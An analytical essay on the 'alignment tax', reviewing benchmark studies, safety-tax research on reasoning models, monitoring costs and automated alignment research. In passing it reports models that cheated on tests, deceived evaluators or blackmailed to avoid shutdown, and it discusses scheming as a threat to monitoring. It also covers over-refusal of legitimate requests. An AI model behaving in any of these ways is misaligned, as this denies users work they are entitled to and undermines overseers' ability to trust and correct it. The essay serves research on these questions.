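# Whether the low alignment tax of chat assistants predicts safety costs for future AI systems

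## What an alignment tax is and which costs the dispute is about

In AI research, alignment means getting an AI system to use its abilities as people intend. This work takes staff time and computing power, and it can make the finished system worse at some tasks. Researchers call any such burden, measured against building the system without this work, an alignment tax or safety tax. One part of the tax, the loss in standard test scores after alignment training, has turned out to be very small for large chat assistants (language models that developers train to answer users in conversation). Some writers infer that the alignment tax will stay low, and that a careful developer therefore need not fall behind a careless one.

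*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a post on LessWrong, a web forum where alignment researchers discuss ideas, states the optimistic side fairly fully. Researchers used to predict that safe advanced AI would cost considerably more than an equally capable unsafe system. The post argues that this looks increasingly unlikely, since alignment training has made nearly all leading models more useful. Its claims are more guarded than the inference people draw from such evidence, as it calls a negative tax speculative and grants that some decisions will still trade performance against alignment.

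Critics of the inference mostly accept the test results but argue that future costs will be of a different kind. A developer with a powerful system that it does not fully trust will have to contain the system and check its work, run monitors over it, wait for reviewers, and withhold some of its capabilities. Whether the low alignment tax of chat assistants helps predict those costs depends on what the existing tests measure, and explaining that requires defining some terms.

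### From base model to agent

Developers build a chat assistant in stages, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes for general readers. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of information but has not been trained to be helpful.

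Post-training then shapes the base model for use. The most important technique here is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training rewards the kind they preferred. Because the judges tend to prefer both useful answers and harmless ones, the same procedure can make a model both safer and more useful. Much of the optimism about the alignment tax comes from this overlap.

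Inference means running a finished model, as when a user asks it to plan a trip. Inference compute is the computing power this takes, and newer models can use more of it on a hard question by working through intermediate steps. A benchmark is a standard set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare models.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer interface, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Bengio and colleagues note that agents are riskier because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

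They also distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters on inputs and outputs. Alignment training changes the model, but many of the precautions that critics have in mind belong to the system around it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but also argues that alignment work must go beyond a model's behaviour in an isolated conversation and include monitoring, among other things.

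### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, gives the most useful breakdown of the costs. His blog post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, shared on LessWrong in January 2023, separates them into three kinds.

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. If the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned model scores a lower Z′, there is a performance tax on that capability.
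- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model: researchers' time, compute, pay for the people who give feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that is aligned enough to use.

Leike guesses that OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The full sequence of steps took about nine months: collecting prompts and example answers, training on them, collecting comparisons, training a second model to predict people's preferences, reinforcement learning, and human evaluation. By the time he wrote, existing code and data had cut the time to three months.

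These numbers partly support the optimists. Most of the development cost did not depend on model size, so it could become a smaller share of the total as models grow, though Leike adds that in practice developers put larger alignment teams on larger models. He also warns that at some point the same techniques will stop working on more capable models, and in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he still describes the field as working "on easy mode".

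### Turning lost performance into compute

A three-point drop in a benchmark score is hard to convert into a cost. Leike proposes measuring how much extra inference compute the aligned model needs to raise its score from Z′ to the unaligned model's score, Z. If it needs T% more, the alignment tax on that capability is T%.

His illustration uses best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to a question and a selection step keeps the best one. Suppose the aligned model matches the unaligned one only if it always writes two answers. Each task then takes twice as much compute as it would with the unaligned model, which is a 100% tax.

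Leike's second example is a model that needs best-of-4 on only 10% of tasks. He multiplies four by 10% to get a tax of 40%, but by the rule he has just used, it should be 30%. If each of 100 tasks takes the unaligned model one unit of compute, the aligned model uses 90 units on the 90 tasks it answers once and 40 units on the ten it answers four times, for a total of 130. The 40% figure counts all four answers on the hard tasks as extra, although the unaligned model would also have written one of them. The same method would give 200% for his first example. In general, using best-of-n on a share f of tasks increases compute by a fraction f × (n − 1), ignoring the compute needed to pick the best answer.

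The error is minor and doesn't invalidate the method. A more serious limitation is that the method assumes more compute will recover the lost performance. That may be reasonable when a model answers slightly less accurately. But if the model refuses a request outright, it may also refuse a hundred further attempts, and the loss can't be expressed as a percentage.

### Where the four future costs fall

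Leike drew up his categories with the assistants of 2022 in mind. The four costs that critics expect fit into them unevenly.

| Future cost | When the developer pays it | Nearest of Leike's taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Containing and checking a model that it does not fully trust | While building the barriers, then on each task | Development and performance |
| Running monitors | On each task | Performance, counted as compute |
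| Waiting for review | Before release, or in the middle of a task | Time to deployment before release; a poor fit afterwards |
| Withholding capabilities | From release onwards | Performance |

Containment means limiting what a system can reach, for instance by running an agent in a closed environment without an internet connection. Engineers have to build and maintain that environment, which is a development tax. An agent that can no longer look things up will also do worse at some jobs, which is a performance tax, even though the model itself has not changed. Checking the agent's work takes additional compute. If a second model uses as much compute to inspect each piece of work as the first used to produce it, the overhead is 100% in Leike's terms.

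A monitor is an automated system that checks a model's inputs, outputs or internal computations for signs of harm. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored, though this varied widely between workloads. Whoever pays for the computing therefore pays about 20% more for answers of the same quality. This is not a performance tax by Leike's definition, because the answers don't get worse, but it seems fair to measure it on the same scale.

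Waiting is harder to classify. If reviewers need a month to approve a new model, that month is a time-to-deployment tax. But a system already in use can also have to wait each time a person or a monitor judges something it has done, and none of Leike's three headings really covers a wait that recurs throughout a system's life. The interval between an action and the judgement on it is the oversight latency. In OpenAI's arrangement, a flag from the monitor pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag was a false alarm. Extra compute does little to make up for such a delay unless the developer can run other tasks in the meantime.

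Withheld capabilities are things a model can do but its developer blocks, restricts to selected users or does not release. Leike counts these as a performance tax and gives an early example. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Two rivals, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and won more users. Leike concedes that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other respects. If the developer later lifts the restriction, the tax looks more like a delay in deployment.

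### What a benchmark comparison leaves out

The evidence for a near-zero tax comes mostly from testing a model on the same benchmark before and after alignment training. The difference in score is a performance tax. It doesn't measure how many people worked on the training or how long it took, and these can be substantial even when the performance tax is small. With InstructGPT, OpenAI recovered most of the benchmark losses it had seen, but Leike estimates that it spent nine months and perhaps a tenth of GPT-3's development cost on the project.

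Common definitions make this gap easy to miss. LessWrong's wiki entry *Alignment Tax* says the term covers developer time and compute as well as performance. Yet it describes the best case, "No Tax", as one in which alignment loses no performance, and concludes that there would then be no reason to deploy an unaligned system. That follows only if lost performance is the whole tax, because a developer that loses nothing on benchmarks could still save months by skipping the alignment work.

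The measurement covers only part of performance. A test of the bare model leaves out the filters, monitors and access limits that a developer adds to the deployed system. It can also miss ways that alignment makes a model more useful. Base models are awkward to use, and Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. On the other hand, refusing legitimate requests makes a model less useful, and the test can miss that too. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be in practice.

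The size of an alignment tax also depends on the baseline. One commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* argued that an assistant trained to be helpful and harmless should be compared with one trained only to be helpful, and doubted that dropping harmlessness would make the assistant any less capable. The post's authors replied that human feedback explains much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model, far beyond a few refusals. That is probably true, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a commercial rival that cuts corners will use the same training to make its product helpful and leave out only the parts that just add safety, rather than ship a raw base model.

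A second commenter distinguished the average effect of alignment work on a model's usefulness from the difference in difficulty between building the nearest safe version of a transformative AI system and building the nearest dangerous one. This is perhaps the more important distinction. The average effect can be positive even if the safe system is much harder to build. Benchmark comparisons are evidence about the average effect, but the forecast about careful developers depends on the difference in difficulty. The authors accepted the distinction and replied that techniques which improve safety and capability together would still be worth finding.

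### Why the size of the cost matters

The size of an alignment tax matters to developers because they compete with rivals who may not face the same tax. If all developers faced the same tax, its size would matter mainly to customers. Bengio and colleagues observe that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals, and that countries may face a similar trade-off. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for language models, because business customers can switch supplier so easily. According to LessWrong, the researcher Paul Christiano identified two ways to deal with the tax: developers and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it until it is easy to accept. How large a tax a cautious developer can bear depends partly on its lead, meaning how many months before its nearest rival it reaches a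 given capability.

Precautions can be very expensive per action without adding much to the total cost. *can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes to reserve such precautions for the small share of tasks that could end in catastrophe. By the formula above, making 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much adds 9.9% to the total cost. This requires knowing which actions belong in that 0.1%. The post suggests that some cases are obvious, such as work on developing new frontier models, and that companies can design their processes to confine critical work to a few places, much as they give only a few employees access to the bank account.

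Leike makes an exception for AI systems that do alignment research inside a company, because they don't compete for customers. If such research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. The tax he worries about there is delay. If alignment research can't keep pace with capabilities, someone has to slow capabilities down, which he expects to be a very difficult coordination problem.

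## Tests of chat assistants before and after alignment training

The belief that alignment training barely reduces performance comes from four studies that Anthropic and OpenAI published between 2021 and 2023. In all four, the largest models lost little or nothing on average. Later studies of smaller open-weight models have found losses that range from about a point to half of a model's score on reasoning tests. Differences in model size, training method and baseline explain part of this apparent conflict.

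### The early results at Anthropic and OpenAI

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested seven Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The main intervention was only a prompt, 4,600 words long, containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The paper compared the models' scores with and without this prompt before each question.

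On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the small models clearly worse and noticeably improved the two largest, which have 13 and 52 billion parameters. The paper suggests that the prompt confuses small models. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, though formatting details changed the score much more.

People who argue that the tax is low often cite this result first, but it doesn't measure the tax from safety training. Two members of the team wrote the prompt ad hoc, and none of its 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The large models did avoid some harmful behaviour anyway, but a developer who wants reliable refusals has to do far more than add this prompt. Askell and colleagues caution that more intensive interventions could still impose a tax.

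*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and it reports an alignment tax. Feedback training lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's scores on several public tests. OpenAI then mixed more of the original pretraining into the feedback training, so that the model kept learning to predict ordinary text while it learned what people preferred.

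| Test (175-billion-parameter models) | GPT-3 | Feedback training | Feedback training with pretraining data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension), with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage), with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
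| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation, no examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Mixing in pretraining data recovered most of the lost performance when the prompt contained a few worked examples. Without examples, the recovery was less consistent, and the DROP score stayed 45% below GPT-3's. Some of that gap may be due to style, because DROP scores an answer by its overlap with a short reference answer, and a model that has learned to answer in full sentences can lose points for extra words. Even so, the paper's usual summary, "minimal regressions", fits the upper rows of the table better than the lower ones.

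The fix, mixing in pretraining data, doubled the training time at the setting OpenAI chose. In Leike's terms, this turned a performance tax into a small development tax. The supervised and reinforcement learning runs for the largest model together used about 65 petaflop/s-days of compute (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second), or 1.8% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Leike's guess for the cost of the whole project was well above that, so most of the money probably went to people, data and experimental runs.

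OpenAI did not train InstructGPT to refuse harmful instructions. Ouyang and colleagues say its greatest limitation is perhaps that it follows them, and when instructed to write biased text, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The low alignment tax they report is therefore mostly the tax from training a model to follow instructions.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of several sizes to be harmless as well as helpful. Anthropic's crowdworkers held conversations with its models and chose the more helpful of two replies. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of the two. The researchers trained the models on both kinds of judgement and averaged each model's accuracy over seven tests of knowledge and language understanding.

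Small models suffered what the paper calls severe alignment taxes. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than the same models without feedback training when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it did. Feedback training also improved the programming scores of models that Anthropic had first specialised in code. The paper's answer to whether alignment training harms the abilities of large models is "an almost-categorical no". According to a footnote, extrapolating from work on small models alone could be misleading, and this is still the main reason for discounting losses in small models.

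OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's scores on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after feedback training. The average rose from 73.7% to 74.0%. Thirteen scores rose and 15 fell, with AP Chemistry up 13.4 points and AP Microeconomics down 13.3. Much of this variation is probably noise, because OpenAI generally ran each exam only once and some exams are short. For example, the AMC 12, a mathematics competition, has 25 questions, so the rise from 20% to 32% amounts to three more correct answers. The average is fairly good evidence against a large general loss, but gains in some subjects could be offsetting real losses in others.

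*GPT-Fathom* (2023), an outside evaluation of OpenAI's earlier models, is slightly less favourable. When OpenAI fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on good example answers, its scores rose on most benchmarks. When it did the same to a stronger base model, scores fell slightly on most benchmarks, except in coding, and a further round of reinforcement learning left them equal to the base model's or slightly lower. This complicates the idea that the tax shrinks steadily as models improve, because the stronger model was the one whose scores fell. The losses were small, though, and *GPT-Fathom* also found that training made models much more likely to solve programming problems on the first attempt that they could previously solve only within a hundred attempts, which saves a lot of money for a customer who pays per answer.

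### Losses in open reasoning models

Researchers returned to the question in 2025 with reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took three open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, using two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the same short piece of reasoning comes before every refusal, while in SafeChain the reasoning is long and specific to the question. They then measured accuracy on three sets of hard problems and the share of 1,000 other harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

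| Version of s1.1-32B | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH500 (mathematics) | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

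DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's accuracy by 31 points, leaving it less accurate than before its reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. The second row of the table is just as important: reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 17% to 60%, though it wasn't meant to remove safeguards. If this is typical, a developer has to redo part of its safety work after each new stage of capability training. That extra work is a development tax, which a comparison of final scores doesn't measure.

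Results for the other two models are less clear. On a model that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model, SafeChain training lowered the GPQA score by only one point, but it also only reduced harmful answers from 51% to 42%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, so the training text resembled the model's own. On the third model, LIMO, SafeChain training lowered the score by 8 points and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, which is hard to describe as a trade-off.

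These models are larger than the 13-billion-parameter point at which Bai and colleagues saw the tax disappear, so size alone can't explain the losses. The training method is a more likely cause. Huang and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy given answers, for five passes over a dataset that contained only refusals, with no ordinary material to preserve other abilities. Ouyang and colleagues had shown three years earlier how much such material helps. The DirectRefusal run took ten minutes on eight chips. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek's own procedure for R1 used reinforcement learning and aimed to improve reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness in the same stage.

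*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) supports this explanation, although it studied training on mathematics rather than safety. Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered a model's average score on six unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning on mathematics left those scores essentially unchanged. If safety training behaves the same way, some of the alignment tax in small academic studies comes from the use of supervised fine-tuning, which is popular with researchers who have little compute because it needs little.

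The results are still relevant to large developers, because the experiment shows how much a crude method can reduce performance, and a company in a hurry might use one. But they are weak evidence about how much performance a well-funded developer loses when it takes care. The 31-point loss and GPT-4's 0.3-point gain measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable.

### Attempts to shrink the loss

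Most research since then has tried to reduce the tax in open models. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a short supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning on questions selected for moderate difficulty, with rewards that a program can check. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other approaches, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety data gives a better trade-off, which seems to contradict DirectRefusal's poor results. Researchers have not settled which features of safety data cause the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the methods then available reduced the loss but left a slight one.

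*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how safety training could weaken a model's other abilities and how to limit the loss. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces some measure of error. A step that reduces errors on safety may also increase errors in coding, for example, because the same parameters serve both. To first order, a step Δθ changes the error on ability *i* by ⟨gᵢ, Δθ⟩, the inner product of the step with that error's gradient gᵢ (the direction in which the error rises fastest). If the inner product is zero, the step leaves that ability roughly unchanged.

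Their method therefore computes gradients on small sets of general tasks, finds the directions these gradients span, and removes the part of each safety step that lies along them. If U is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the safety gradient g becomes g − U(Uᵀg). For example, suppose the safety gradient is (3, 4) and coding depends only on the first coordinate. The method keeps (0, 4). This step leaves coding unchanged, but its length falls from 5 to 4, so each step makes less progress on safety.

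Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this protection holds only for small training steps, so the method has to recompute the gradients as training goes on, and that it covers only the abilities the researchers thought to include. On two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they report that the average gain from safety training rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for one and from 19.7% to 33.0% for the other. That average appears to combine safety scores with scores for truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness, so it shows a better overall balance but doesn't measure how much of the tax is left.

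Alignment can also begin earlier, during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with about 1% of the training text made up of synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. The models were then tested on scenarios that offered two options, one of them misaligned but tempting. Adding the synthetic documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the share was 9% for the model trained on the documents and 34% for the model trained without them.

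On seven benchmarks the treated model averaged 45%, against 49% for the untreated one. Adding the documents only near the end of training reduced the average loss to two points. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, which fits the averages but understates the losses on some individual tests. The model that saw the documents throughout training lost 11 points on each of two reasoning benchmarks, and both late-stage versions lost 6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers could not repeat runs to see how much scores vary by chance, because each run took about 20,000 hours on high-end chips. A loss of a few points is roughly what one would expect at this model size from Bai and colleagues' results, but it does not show that a frontier model would lose the same amount, or nothing.

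### The baseline problem

The early studies mostly used a raw model as the baseline. Raw models are awkward to use, so some of the improvement after alignment training comes from the model interpreting requests better.

Bai and colleagues found that feedback training improved their large models' results when the prompt had no examples, but not when it had some. A few examples show a raw model what kind of answer to give, and with them it did as well as the aligned model. OpenAI faced the same difficulty with GPT-4. It limited its comparison to multiple-choice questions because the aligned model's ability to follow instructions would probably have given it an unfair advantage in written answers. This makes the comparison a better measure of knowledge, but it leaves out the kind of work people mostly use an assistant for.

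The commenter on LessWrong wanted a different baseline, an assistant trained only to be helpful. Suppose helpfulness training adds five points to a score and harmlessness training takes away three. The assistant would then score two points higher than the raw model, but three points lower than a competitor's assistant trained only for helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic came close to measuring this difference. They trained one set of models for helpfulness alone and another for both helpfulness and harmlessness, then asked crowdworkers to compare their replies. The helpful-only models were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. The models trained for both were much less harmful and still "very helpful". They also found a measurable tension between the two aims. Models trained to predict human preferences for one aim did much worse than chance at predicting preferences for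 the other, although larger models handled a mixture of the two better.

This is the early result most relevant to a forecast about competition, and it is moderately encouraging but limited. The crowdworkers rated conversations and did not test ability on hard tasks, and the models were 2022 research models that could only answer in text. The same comparison for a current flagship model, covering coding, research and long agent tasks as well as conversation, would be more useful than further studies of models with 7 billion parameters. Outsiders can't run this comparison on closed models because they don't have the weights.

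The small open studies have better baselines. Huang and colleagues started from working reasoning models, and Sun and colleagues from models that already followed instructions, so both baselines are close to what a developer would have if it skipped the last stage of safety training. But these studies used small models and crude training, while the studies of large commercial models have poor baselines. Neither kind of study provides the measurement needed to infer safety costs for future systems.

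### Questions that call for caution

An economics exam has no questions that a cautious model should refuse, so a model's score would stay the same even if safety training made the model useless for legitimate work on viruses or computer security.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) was designed to address this gap. It used harmless questions that sound dangerous, which are likely to trigger any caution a model has learned. For each of four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, the study compared the released version with one that had been mathematically edited to remove its tendency to refuse. An AI judge, GPT-5-mini, chose the more helpful answer in each pair, and the safety cost was the share of comparisons that the edited model won. The judge agreed reasonably well with three human annotators.

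Two identical models would each win half of the comparisons that don't end in a tie, so an alignment tax of 50% does not mean that the model has lost half its usefulness. The questions are also deliberately close to the boundary of what is safe. If such questions make up a small share of ordinary use, even a large loss on them would barely change the overall average.

With those cautions, the study found losses that earlier methods miss. On the hardest set of questions, most of the loss came from refusals. On the two milder sets, the released and altered models refused about equally often, but the judge preferred one answer to the other, most often because it was more practical or more thorough. Counting refusals would have shown almost no loss on those sets. For a user who needs a complete answer, one that leaves things out without saying so may be worse than a refusal, because the user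 doesn't know to look elsewhere.

Yoon and colleagues asked the same questions in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, the alignment tax was higher in the other languages than in English, and the differences were smaller for Llama 3.3. The researchers conclude that the tax is consistently higher for non-English users, but this overstates their results, because Qwen3's tax was 57% in English and averaged 48% in the other languages.

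They explain the exception well. Qwen3's safety training largely failed to take effect outside English, so the model had little caution to interfere with its answers and less protection against harmful ones. To check their method, they trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in whether 20,000 of the 80,000 training examples were English safety data. The tax was again higher in English, at 58%, than in the other languages they could test, where it averaged 42%. Any benchmark result that shows no tax could likewise reflect missing safety, and the only way to find out is to measure safety on the same kind of input, as Huang and colleagues did when they found that LIMO had lost 8 points with no gain in safety.

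Even a perfect version of this test would cover only one model answering one question at a time. Tice and colleagues say realistic tests of misalignment would need long contexts and tools, which their models can't handle. The early studies also scored short answers, and none of them accounted for the drawbacks of a monitor, a delay or a restriction.

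## Arguments for and against projecting today's low cost forward

Anyone who projects today's low alignment tax onto future systems needs a reason to think that whatever keeps it low will last. Optimists mostly point to commercial demand for systems that do what customers ask, and to the possibility that AI systems will soon do most of the safety work. Critics reply that today's methods require people to judge what a model has done, and that at some point people won't be able to.

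### Customers already pay for some alignment

*The case for a negative alignment tax* notes that the leading developers all adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, including some that seem to care little about alignment, and concludes that competition forced them to. A customer who uses an agent to process invoices wants it to follow instructions, admit when it fails and leave other files alone. Alignment researchers want the same things, so developers would pay for much of this work even if nobody worried about catastrophe. Mistakes also become more expensive as agents take on longer jobs, which should make customers care more about reliability. On this argument, the tax could fall as systems improve.

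The post also expresses hope for techniques that make a system more capable because they make it safer. After human feedback, its main example is rewarding each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer. The post credits this method with a fourfold improvement in the resistance of OpenAI's o1 model to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it trained o1 this way. The post's other main example is the research idea that AI systems might cooperate better and be less dangerous if they represent people's minds and interests.

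*There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* proposes that for almost any agent that achieves a goal safely, some other agent would achieve more of it unsafely. Let A be all the systems a developer could build on a given budget, S the safe ones among them, and u(x) the usefulness of system x. Every system in S is also in A, so the maximum of u over S can't exceed the maximum over A, and the lowest possible tax is zero. A negative measured tax means that the baseline wasn't the best system available, and raw base models certainly aren't. The argument doesn't establish how large the gap is, and it could be too small to matter.

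One commenter on the negative-tax post said that even if 90% of alignment methods gave developers a net benefit, the other 10% would still be a tax. As with helpfulness and harmlessness training, the gains don't offset the losses, because a rival can adopt the beneficial methods and skip the rest.

The most general version of this objection is the earlier distinction between the average effect of safety work on usefulness and the extra difficulty of building a safe transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) rather than a dangerous one. The commenter who drew this distinction added a third quantity, which is how much harder it is to build the kind of transformative AI developers are likely to pursue if it has to be safe. This matters because developers may never attempt the easiest safe design. The commenter called it "way too hasty" to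 be optimistic based on the average alone.

The post accepts the distinction and defends its proposal on the grounds that companies will push ahead anyway and are more likely to use a safety technique if it also makes money. That is a good reason to look for such techniques, but it is weaker as a forecast, because nobody has shown that the measures a very capable system needs will be profitable. Customers notice when an agent ignores instructions, but they have much less reason to pay to prevent a failure that happens once in ten million tasks or mainly harms other people.

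The current alignment tax also looks low because developers choose their own safety measures. Tice and colleagues advise researchers to design methods that fit into existing training and reduce capability only slightly, because developers are more likely to adopt them. The advice is sensible, but this preference means that the measures in use are disproportionately those with a low tax. The current figure therefore reflects the tax developers were willing to accept, which may be less than safety required.

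### When people can no longer judge the work

A method with a low alignment tax may also stop working as models become more capable. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem* treats competitiveness and scaling as separate parts of a safety goal, where scaling means confidence that the same techniques would work on more capable models. A technique can do well on one but badly on the other.

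In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that Anthropic's current methods may not scale because they rely on people understanding a model's output. People need to understand it to produce training data, check transcripts and decide whether an evaluation measures the right thing. If a model's work becomes too hard for them to follow, they will sometimes reward answers that look right but aren't, and training will teach the model to produce more of them. The developer could still raise the model's score on an alignment test, but it would no longer know whether a higher score meant the model was better aligned.

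For the same reason, Leike had warned in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* against assuming that OpenAI's early reductions in alignment time would continue. More capable models would need a different procedure, in which AI systems help people evaluate hard tasks, and its infrastructure was still being developed. Three years later, he reports that Anthropic devoted much of its 2025 research on supervising more capable systems to training models for hard tasks without clear right answers, but has made little progress, and he doesn't know why.

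The same post contains some of the best evidence for optimism. Several models from early 2025 cheated on programming tests or deceived evaluators, and Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo about it. Over the next six months, models scored much better in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour from another and a third judges the result. Anthropic added a modest amount of training data to stop behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, that behaviour almost disappeared from its tests. Many people had expected such problems to be much harder to fix. Still, anyone who reads a transcript can recognise blackmail, so this success is weak evidence about failures that people can't recognise.

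A possible reply is that developers have already started to manage without reliable human judgement. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* says that models have arguably passed the point where human supervision was enough, and that alignment has kept improving because models can monitor other models. This works because current models show little sign of scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own) or of colluding with each other. The post calls this perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far, and warns that if models began to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

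It also says that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes. This matters for the forecast because the required level of safety rises with the stakes. An error rate that is acceptable in a system that drafts emails may be unacceptable in one that runs a laboratory. Safety costs could therefore rise even if alignment improves every year.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

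Most of the development tax is spending on skilled people and their experiments, so cheap AI researchers could reduce it a great deal. Leike's post mentions an informal poll at Anthropic around November 2025, in which managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an experiment from early 2026 in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic says the copies outperformed human researchers.

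*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) took this further with ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor blocked methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour.

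The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed, combined across three to five tests by a geometric mean. Closing 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another gives √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%, and a method that makes no progress on even one test scores zero. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

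Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans worked on. For deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. This headline comparison exaggerates the difference because it compares the agents' best result with the human average. Anthropic says the best human proposal did much better than 20% and that the agents' method beat it by 20%. The agents could also revise their methods after seeing scores, whereas the humans had one attempt.

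Even so, a company could run the whole automated search for about the price of one human proposal. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost at most $960 over 48 hours, not counting the cost of the chips used for training and the monitors. One researcher working eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200.

In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, it produced about 2,400 training examples that brought the model's score in an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Solutions did not qualify if they made the model refuse more harmless requests or notice more often that it was being tested. This is the study's most relevant result for future costs, but the comparison probably overstates how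 well the automated method works. Sonnet 5 selected its solution for its score on an audit of these ten failures, while Anthropic's training had to deal with many other failures.

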